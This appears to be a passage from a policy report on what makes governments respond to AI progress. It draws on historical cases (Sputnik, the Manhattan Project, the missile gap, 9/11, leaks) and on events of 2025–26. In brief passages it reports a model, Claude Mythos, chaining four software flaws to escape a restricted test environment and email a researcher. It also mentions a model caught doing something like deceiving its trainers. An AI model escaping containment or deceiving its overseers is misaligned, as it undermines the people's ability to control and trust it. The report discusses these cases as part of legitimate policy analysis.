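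Three cases are very few, and they are famous because governments responded. No summit followed when Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A fair list of public jumps in AI would include many that no government acted on, so any single jump is much less likely to bring a response than these cases suggest.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known reason for expecting that a jump in capability won't move a government by itself. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. In five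 of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke.

Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and glance at others, who are staying calm for the same reason. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving.

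Yudkowsky argues that no AI milestone will work like this, because people can always disagree about what it means. When a computer does something that seemed to need general intelligence, people can conclude either that machines are getting close to it or that the task was easier than they thought. Researchers mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that chess was easier than it had seemed. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence of general progress, but he admitted that nobody could prove it.

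Even experts may not see a breakthrough coming. Yudkowsky points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Progress depends on what the leading project knows, so outsiders will be surprised more often than insiders.

AI's record since then mostly supports his view of milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signs of AGI. Machines have now done all of these, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is close. The page's example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and people kept arguing about whether AGI was close.

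But governments acted in 2023 without agreeing that AGI was near. Yudkowsky was mainly writing about when researchers should start work on safety, and officials can hold a hearing or fund an institute while they are still unsure. His argument is stronger against the last step, in which the state takes control, because a president who seizes an industry over something that might happen risks looking very foolish if it doesn't.

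Yudkowsky also predicted that people wouldn't feel able to say AGI was ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. But most of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 said they expected AGI within ten years. Either he was too pessimistic about what people would admit, or AGI will arrive soon.

### Replies and later doubts

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people react too slowly. But she denies that they need an alarm, and notes that they often ignore real ones. In one filmed version of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stays put even while a fire alarm rings.

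In Grace's view, concern usually builds gradually. When people notice what might be smoke, for example, one asks about it, another goes to look, and the group slowly changes its mind. She also cites the ozone layer. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. This is close to the sandpile that Baumgartner and Jones describe, and it fits 2023 better than Yudkowsky's account does. But the process can be slow. The first paper on the danger to the ozone layer appeared in 1974, and governments didn't agree on a worldwide treaty until 1987.

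Grace also thinks a respected person's warning works more like an alarm than a technical achievement does, because the person takes responsibility for the judgement. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. Later that month he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Officials could already look at GPT-4 for themselves, but the signatories made it respectable to worry. It is hard to say how much would have happened without the statement, so even 2023 isn't a pure case of a jump in capability moving governments by itself.

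Others doubt that even a harmful event would be enough. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated Covid as a practice run for AI. He argued that if governments would not restrict risky research on viruses after a pandemic, they would not restrict AI, which has far more money behind it. Readers replied that governments had paid to fix the Y2K computer bug and to track dangerous asteroids before either caused a disaster. Both cases differ from AI, though, because engineers knew exactly what the Y2K bug was and when it would strike, and no industry was making large profits from asteroids.

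In May 2025 Trump signed an order that restricted federal funding for the kind of dangerous research Soares used as his test case. The order counts against his claim that nothing would change, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began, under a president who already believed that a laboratory had caused it.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event's effect depends largely on what people believed beforehand. She argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning shot works if people already knew it would be a sign of danger, if they recognise it quickly, and if it points to a next step. ChatGPT worked as a warning shot for her because she had studied linguistics and was sure computers couldn't talk like that. She quit her job and started the group within months. By contrast, researchers had long said that an AI caught deceiving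 its trainers would be a reason to stop, but when an experiment at Anthropic found a model doing something very like it, they argued about whether it counted.

Her conditions explain the cases quite well. After Sputnik the next step was obvious, since the United States could launch its own satellite. After ChatGPT people proposed a pause, a licensing system, a new agency and more research, and Congress chose none of them. One reader commented on Elmore's post that ChatGPT had set off a flurry of policymaking but that little of it had lasted. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests deciding on responses in advance, partly because an alarming event could easily lead to a bad policy. Grace similarly argues that people write the rules for fire drills long before there is any smoke, so nobody thinks they are panicking.

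### When the public cannot see the jump

In *AI 2027* the most important jumps happen inside OpenBrain. The weak official response to Agent-2 is roughly what the theories would predict. The public and policymakers learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but only the silo and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The silo also looks a lot like a policy monopoly, with a small group of specialists, a favourable image of the technology as America's lead over China, and a public that can't object because it doesn't know what is happening.

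A private briefing also lacks an alarm's main benefit. An official who leaves it worried doesn't know whether colleagues outside the room would agree, and isn't allowed to ask them. The President's technology industry advisers affect him much like the two calm actors in the smoke experiment, though unlike the actors, they may believe what they say.

In AI 2027, the public sees one jump directly, the release of Agent-3-mini in July 2027. The release is the scenario's equivalent of ChatGPT's, but it leads to no new government controls. That seems plausible, since the product is American, makes money and keeps China behind. But the scenario may be too pessimistic about Congress, which held hearings in 2023 over a much less capable chatbot.

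A government can still wake up if the progress is secret, because a president can act on what only he and his staff have seen. But he would have to do it without the public pressure that pushed Eisenhower. Aschenbrenner's version is easier to believe in this respect, because he expects much of the progress before The Project to be visible in products, company revenues and people's jobs. The more companies keep their best models to themselves, the less his comparison with 2023 applies.

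## Can an intelligence report or a leaked document move a government?

Even when a company keeps its best AI models from the public, officials may learn about them from an intelligence report or a leak to a newspaper. They can ignore a secret report without anyone outside government asking why, but after a leak they have to explain themselves. Governments have responded to both kinds of information before any disaster, but usually because a war, an election or an expiring law also gave them a reason to act.

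### How the atomic bomb got its budget

Aschenbrenner's main precedent for The Project is the Manhattan Project, which grew out of secret scientific advice before any atomic weapon existed. It therefore looks like a case of a government waking up without a disaster. The official histories support much of his account, but they also show how much the Manhattan Project owed to the Second World War.

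Physicists approached the US government first. In March 1939, weeks after experiments confirmed that uranium atoms can split, Enrico Fermi met Navy officials, who expressed interest and asked for updates. In August, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that he believed Germany was supporting the research. Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe and didn't discuss the letter until 11 October, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). He was noncommittal at first but was persuaded at breakfast the next morning.

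His new committee recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for Fermi's experiments, and in February 1940 the government provided $6,000. Aschenbrenner blames incompetent officials for giving so little. But in 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and the graphite reactor he wanted to build would have been much too big to use as a bomb. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's early account. By comparison, a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

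The advice improved in 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work. In May its committee told him that a bomb would come at some unknown date, certainly not before 1945. A second review in July offered no prospect of immediate applications. Days later Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists the British government had asked to determine whether a bomb was possible. They estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and it could be ready in about two years.

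Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before producing anything, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. A third American review confirmed in November that a bomb was feasible and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush's colleague James Conant announced an "all out" effort.

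Some of Aschenbrenner's dates are a bit off. Situational Awareness says that the British government concluded in March 1941 that an atomic bomb was inevitable, and that the American committee then ignored the British report for months. The MAUD Committee in London didn't finish that report until July. The March date is common, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also gives it when introducing an excerpt from the report (MAUD Committee, 1941). It may come from the physicist James Chadwick, who recalled long afterwards that he had realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable.

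The American government was slow between 1939 and 1941, but it moved fairly quickly once it had a convincing report. Aschenbrenner is right that the chairman of its committee held back the report, but Bush and Conant had seen a draft in July, and Bush went to the president about twelve weeks later. Conant received the official copy only on 3 October, six days before that meeting.

The decision to make an all-out attempt dates from December 1941, but the biggest commitments came later. In May 1942 Conant estimated that taking all five promising methods to production would cost $500 million, more than 1,600 times the value of all the projects approved by November 1941. Roosevelt approved the plan to expand the programme in June, and the Army set up the Manhattan District in August.

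Pearl Harbor didn't cause the decision, then, but the war in Europe, already a disaster without atomic weapons, had done a great deal to bring it about. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Bush got Roosevelt's approval for a national research organisation in less than ten minutes. Britain had studied the bomb because it was fighting Germany, and American scientists feared that Germany was ahead. As Gosling describes it, the scientists had too little money and no deadlines until Pearl Harbor, after which they had plenty of money but too little time.

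One part of this story strongly supports Aschenbrenner. According to the Smyth Report, Conant wrote in the spring of 1942 that if atomic bombs would be decisive, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend on them, but that nobody knew how effective they would be. The government went ahead anyway. So officials will sometimes spend enormous sums on a potentially decisive weapon before anyone has shown that it works, though they may well need to be at war first.

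Einstein's letter was alarming enough, but the British report gave Bush the bomb's weight, a way to deliver it and a date by which it could be ready. Officials today receive plenty of warnings about superintelligence that resemble Einstein's letter. They would probably respond better to an estimate of when a particular AI system could do a particular military job and what it would cost, especially if the estimate came from scientists they already trusted.

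### The missile gap

Intelligence can also mobilise a government when it is wrong. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in operation sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, and even that was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, but the United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles deployed than the Soviet Union, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out.

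The analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but very little about how many missiles the Soviet Union was making. They would have preferred to give no number, but military planners needed one. When they found no firm evidence of missile sites, they reasoned that the sites might exist anyway. They also expected the Soviet Union to build up its force steadily, but it had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* nevertheless describes these estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous".

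The estimates were secret, but politicians on both sides used the conclusions in public. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. The National Park Service writes that spy-plane photographs had already disproved the gap, but that the administration couldn't say so without revealing its spying. The CIA's history dates the discovery of the error to 1961, so the administration knew less than that account suggests. By then Kennedy was president and supported the new Minuteman missile. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of them.

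According to the CIA's account, the estimates contributed to the crisis, but the main cause was the visible run of Soviet missile and space successes that began in 1957. As with Sputnik, a rival's public achievements had the largest effect. The secret estimates then helped politicians turn a general fear into a specific number of missiles.

An estimate of China's best unreleased AI model could go wrong in much the same way. The revised missile estimate, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, rested partly on the first positive identification of Soviet launch complexes. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the images wouldn't show what the AI models inside can do. Analysts would have to guess from chips, electricity and published research, and officials have more to fear from guessing too low than too high. The US government could therefore mobilise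 before any disaster because of a Chinese lead that doesn't exist.

### The warning of August 2001

On 6 August 2001 President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity inside the United States consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks. Thirty-six days later al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the National Security Council held no meeting in response to the brief to discuss the threat of an attack at home.

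The government was well aware of bin Laden. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, more than 40 articles in the president's daily briefs related to him. The CIA's director said that the system was "blinking red". Bush told the commission that he already knew al-Qaeda was dangerous, and that he remembered being heartened that the FBI had 70 investigations under way.

The warnings produced a vigorous response abroad. The United States launched operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells, closed its embassy in Yemen and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. Agencies that worked overseas had experience of such threats and a "playbook" for dealing with them. Domestic agencies lacked that experience, and nobody had told them to write a playbook of their own. After hearing about the threat at a meeting on 5 July, several of their representatives thought they weren't allowed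 to warn their field offices.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Most of that summer's reports pointed overseas, and few gave a time, place or method. The deputy defense secretary wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American reactions. The 9/11 Commission couldn't say for certain whether the reports related to the attacks that came. Even so, the government responded very differently at home and abroad to the same general warning, acting where people already knew what to do.

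A warning about a dangerous model in an American laboratory would be a domestic matter. Officials could believe the warning and still have no procedure for responding, as players in RAND's exercise found when they asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug. A real administration without emergency plans would probably start by commissioning a study. In *AI 2027*, the White House has been drawing up such plans since August, which helps explain why it can respond to the October leak so fast.

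### Spies in the laboratories

In both forecasts, officials react strongly when they discover Chinese spies in American AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 protects only against low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, and the AI Futures Project describes protection against states as "barely on the horizon".

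*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. That is possible, but the publicly documented cases are much more modest. In the clearest one, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two technology companies in China. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

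In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the break-in more than a year later. Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI after the break-in, had sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. He says the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

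These cases had nothing like the effect Aschenbrenner predicts, in which every member of Congress has a strong opinion. Washington treated Ding's theft mostly as a matter for the courts. But Ding took hardware secrets, and the OpenAI hacker took details from staff discussions. Neither is known to have taken the weights of a leading model, so Aschenbrenner's prediction hasn't had a fair test. The OpenAI case exposes a weak point in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain tells the White House that Agent-2 has been stolen, because a company has good reason to keep quiet about a theft if it expects the news to bring soldiers into its offices.

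Exposed espionage did change the law in the early atomic age. In February 1946, while Congress was debating a bill on who should control atomic energy, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Congress then made the bill's secrecy rules much stricter. The law that President Truman signed that August stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had persuaded Vannevar Bush that a bomb was possible. This is about as strong a reaction as Aschenbrenner could want, but the government already owned the bomb and Congress was already working on the law.

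### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect by opening many accounts with the stronger model's owner and asking millions of questions. The developer doesn't get the weights, but its model can gain some of the stronger model's skills at a fraction of the original cost.

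In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to do this with OpenAI's models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three in Washington, had by far the fewest, at about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

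Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for strict controls on chip exports to China. The findings may still be true, since Anthropic could see the accounts and gave fairly detailed figures. It is much harder to tell how much the Chinese models improved as a result, because a company can ask a rival's model millions of questions and still get mostly what it could have taught its own model in some other way.

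The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. He promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. This official response came without a disaster, as nobody had died and no one had stolen a file in the usual sense.

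The response also left the companies in charge. Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese infiltration to convince officials that startups can't be trusted with the technology, but in the distillation dispute officials concluded that the startups deserved help. The fictional President in *AI 2027* reasons similarly after Agent-2 is stolen, when he protects OpenBrain and attacks its Chinese rival. Washington would probably blame the companies only after a far more serious loss, most likely of the weights themselves.

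### When the public finds out

In the summer of 2001 a senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center and a colleague were so worried about al-Qaeda that they considered resigning in order to go public. They were thinking of the other way to move a government, which is to tell everyone what it already knows. Three famous disclosures had very different results:

| Disclosure | What people learned | What the US government did |
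|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, June 1971 | Successive administrations had misled the public about the Vietnam War | It went to court to stop publication and lost; American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973 |
| Snowden documents, June 2013 | The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans | Congress ended this bulk collection in June 2015 |
| Facebook Files, September 2021 | Facebook's own research linked Instagram to body-image problems in some teenage girls | Senators held hearings within weeks; a children's online safety bill passed the Senate in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it |

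All three got enormous publicity, but only the documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists led fairly directly to a federal law, so publicity can't explain the difference. Even then, the first attempt failed in July 2013, when the House voted 217 to 205 against cutting off money for the phone programme.

Two years later the programme's opponents had a much easier task. The legal provision behind it was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters now had to win a vote to keep it. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the provision had never authorised bulk collection. A replacement was also ready, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones. Congress left in place much of the other surveillance that Snowden had revealed, and later renewed the law behind an important part of it.

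Opponents of the Vietnam War had no such deadline. The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of decisions made before President Nixon took office, and he was already withdrawing troops. The papers damaged public trust and probably strengthened Congress's wish to limit presidents' power to wage war, but their effect is hard to separate from the war's. Nixon directed his most energetic response at the leaker, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study. A White House team burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the burglary later became part of the Watergate scandal.

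To respond to the Facebook leak, Congress would have had to impose new duties on a rich and popular company, and if it did nothing, nothing changed. The Senate eventually passed its bill by 91 votes to 3, so indifference among legislators wasn't the main obstacle. Britain and the European Union were already preparing online safety laws when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed herself as the source, and both finished them within about two years. The EU's AI Act had a similar head start when ChatGPT appeared.

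A disclosure therefore seems most likely to change policy when officials face a decision they can't put off, or when they can act without passing a new law. The leak in *AI 2027* meets the second condition, because the President can change OpenBrain's contract without asking Congress. The memo is also about something happening now, and the researchers who wrote it want one specific step. These facts make a response within weeks believable, even though the law that followed Snowden's leak took two years.

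No deadline forces the President to go beyond the Oversight Committee, and if he does nothing further, OpenBrain keeps running Agent-4. The committee lets him tell the public that he has taken charge while he postpones the decision the researchers asked for. Given ordinary politics, many presidents would probably stop there, and that is more or less what happens in the race ending.

### Leaks from AI companies so far

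The first important leak from a leading AI company in this period concerned how it treated its staff. In May 2024 Vox published documents showing that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI's chief executive apologised, and within days the company said it would drop the terms. In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks.

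This shows that a leak can change a company's behaviour quickly when the company is embarrassed and the remedy is easy. The employees' campaign also helped to put whistleblowers on legislators' agenda. But officials learned nothing from the leak about how powerful or dangerous OpenAI's models were.

Officials reacted faster to a leak about chatbots and children. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal guidelines at Meta allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protected children using their chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots that autumn, although legislators had begun work on it before the leak. Parents had also sued over the suicides of teenagers who had confided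 in chatbots, so people were already associating the technology with deaths.

Anyone could understand what was wrong with Meta's guidelines, and no senator risked looking foolish by objecting to them. A memo about a model's hidden goals is much harder to use in politics, because the evidence would be statistical tests and signs inside the model, and the company's other experts would dispute what they meant. The public outcry in *AI 2027* is plausible mainly because Agent-4 arrives after months of layoffs and growing hostility to AI, which would make people ready to believe the worst.

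The closest real event to the exposure of a secret model came on 26 March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, revealed that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos where anyone could find it. According to the draft, the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and a wave of models was coming that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their defences.

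Anthropic exposed the files by accident, without a whistleblower. Its publishing software made new files public unless someone changed a setting, and nobody had. Two security researchers found and reviewed the material, and one of them counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. They included details of a private retreat for European chief executives. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the exposure as part of a significant security lapse. Anthropic blamed human error, closed public access to the files and confirmed that it was testing the model. Days later, it accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

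The Mythos leak shows that the public can learn of a major jump in capability before the company announces it. But the leak on its own probably had little effect on governments. Anthropic had written the draft for publication, and it announced the model less than two weeks later. Anything officials did after that could have been a response to the model rather than the leak. The fictional memo about Agent-4 is different because OpenBrain never intended to publish it.

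The two accidents are also weak evidence that an AI company could lose something more valuable, since a company can be careless with blog posts and still guard its model weights well. But a foreign intelligence service would try much harder than a journalist.

### The law on AI whistleblowers

California, where several of the leading American AI companies are based, now gives some legal protection to employees who report a danger. The state's law on advanced AI, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. Large developers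 must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who stumbles on the evidence may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't cover going to a newspaper, which is what the whistleblower in *AI 2027* does. A member of OpenBrain's safety team could lawfully take the memo about Agent-4 to the attorney general instead, provided it wasn't classified. The attorney general might then investigate quietly, and the President would be under no public pressure, so the disclosure would work more like an intelligence report than a leak.

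At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations of the law to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would stop companies from using contracts to take that protection away. It would improve on California's law by covering more employees and letting them go to Congress, whose members can hold hearings and have no reason to protect the White House from embarrassment. But it wouldn't give people a general right to hand documents to the press.

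Earlier events in *AI 2027* make the leak less likely. By October, OpenBrain has already sidelined or fired safety sympathisers, and the White House has wiretapped the staff. If the memo is classified, whoever leaks it also risks prosecution under the law the government used to charge Ellsberg and Snowden.

Suppose each of the ten alignment staff in the silo has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the memo, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is then about 40 per cent. If the company removes the five most worried and each of the other five is half as likely to leak, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the 50 officials in the silo, who could also leak. But the example shows how much a company can reduce the chance of a leak by removing a few people.

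Screening staff can still fail to prevent leaks. Ellsberg and Snowden both held security clearances, and each leak took only one determined person. A company that screened its staff for known critics would probably have kept Ellsberg, a former Marine officer who worked at the Pentagon and supported the war before he changed his mind.

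## What did governments do when AI made large jumps in 2025 and 2026?

By December 2026 governments had faced real versions of several of these triggers. A Chinese company released a startlingly good model, an American model alarmed the White House, and AI agents broke into a company's systems. Nobody died in any of these events. The strongest response came in June 2026, a month before the break-in, when a US directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for less than three weeks.

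The table lists the main government actions, what prompted each, and how far each got on the four-step scale. Some placements are judgement calls because officials rarely act for one reason.

| Date | What the state did | Main trigger | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices | Capability (a rival's) | Notices |
| February–March 2026 | The Pentagon threatened and then blacklisted Anthropic | Politics | None |
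| April–May 2026 | White House officials held emergency calls about Claude Mythos | Capability | Some officials believe |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signed an order on voluntary vetting of new models | Capability | Mobilises, slightly |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models | Capability | Takes control, briefly |
| August 2026 | The White House worked with companies on secret safety measures | Incident | Some officials believe |
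| September 2026 | The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents | Incident and politics | Notices |
| September–October 2026 | Trump signed an accord with AI companies and created a task force | Politics and incident | Believes, mainly in AI's promise |
| November 2026 | California sued OpenAI | Incident | Mobilises legal powers |
| December 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) told sensitive networks to change their encryption faster | Capability | Mobilises, for one problem |

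### DeepSeek was not much of a Sputnik

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and anyone could download it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

R1 had little effect on Washington compared with Sputnik, even though a rival's public achievement may be the kind of jump most likely to move a government. Texas, Taiwan and Australia were among the governments that banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, but they were worried about where users' data went, not about AGI. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It let sales resume in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a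 much better chip, the H200.

Trump also revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, and the next day OpenAI and its partners announced plans at the White House to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Both were being prepared before anyone in Washington had tried the model. The response may have been weak partly because the obvious remedy was to spend more, and private companies were already doing that. R1 gave officials another argument for what they already wanted to do. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not by worrying about safety, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

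The policy stayed much the same for the rest of the year. In December, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described a hands-off, pro-growth approach. By then Congress had twice refused to block state AI laws, although the administration wanted it to. In November Trump had launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research, with an order that compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission brought no AI company under government control. The European Commission also proposed in November to delay parts of the AI Act by up to 16 months.

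### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to force a leading AI company to change its behaviour because it wanted fewer limits on military use of AI, not because it was worried about superintelligence. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

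Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop the restrictions. In late February he declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms connected to foreign adversaries, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. Federal judge Rita Lin then blocked the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

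FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*'s timelines, counts the threat as a match because the government in the scenario also prepares to use the Defense Production Act. The match is loose, since the President in the scenario wants to use the law to concentrate computing power in one company and win a race, while Hegseth wanted a supplier to accept his terms of use. He didn't ask who should be allowed to build advanced AI or whether a startup could guard it, so the dispute doesn't count as a step towards waking up.

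It does bear on the last step, though, because senior officials were willing to threaten a leading AI company with a Cold War law over a fairly ordinary contract dispute. That makes it easier to believe they would do so over something bigger. *AI 2027* expects the courts to be slow and to defer to the president, but in this case a judge ruled against the officials within weeks.

### Claude Mythos

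Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, less than two weeks after the accidental leak of its drafts. According to FutureSearch, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. *AI 2027* had explained the hacking ability of its fictional Agent-1 in the same way.

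In one test, researchers put Mythos in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. It chained four flaws to reach the internet, then emailed a researcher. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 40 organisations so that they could fix their software first.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation published five months later, which also appeared as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), gives the fullest account of what happened next inside the White House. Officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). A senior official called the model a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise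 the banks. He, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials later met almost daily about risks and safeguards.

These are anonymous recollections, and some of the people involved had spent months losing arguments about regulation, which gave them a reason to stress how worried they were. But reports from the time describe a similar mood. In early May Axios wrote that Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, and The Information described fears among groups ranging from bank executives to intelligence agencies. Several of the most powerful people in the US government became convinced that advanced AI was urgent because of a model that had hurt no one. This is the best real example of what both forecasts predict.

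Mythos also undid much of the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic within weeks. The NSA had kept working with the company throughout, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The president had publicly told his government to drop Anthropic, but the company's next model was good enough that other agencies now wanted exemptions. One person quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) dismissed the ban as the result of "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". The White House began to draft guidance that would let agencies get around the ban.

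### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director began negotiating a testing framework with the big AI companies, which told it what wording they would not accept, according to TechCentral.ie. In early May the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios. The head of Anthropic's testing team had guessed that competitors would need six to eighteen months to catch up, but OpenAI took about four weeks.

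Trump was due to sign an order on vetting on 21 May, but called it off. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had warned him that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to Politico reporting cited in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The reversal surprised Wiles and Bessent, who then pushed Trump to sign a weaker version.

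He signed it on 2 June. The order has two main parts:

- The NSA runs secret tests of what the most advanced models can do, and its director decides which models the order covers.
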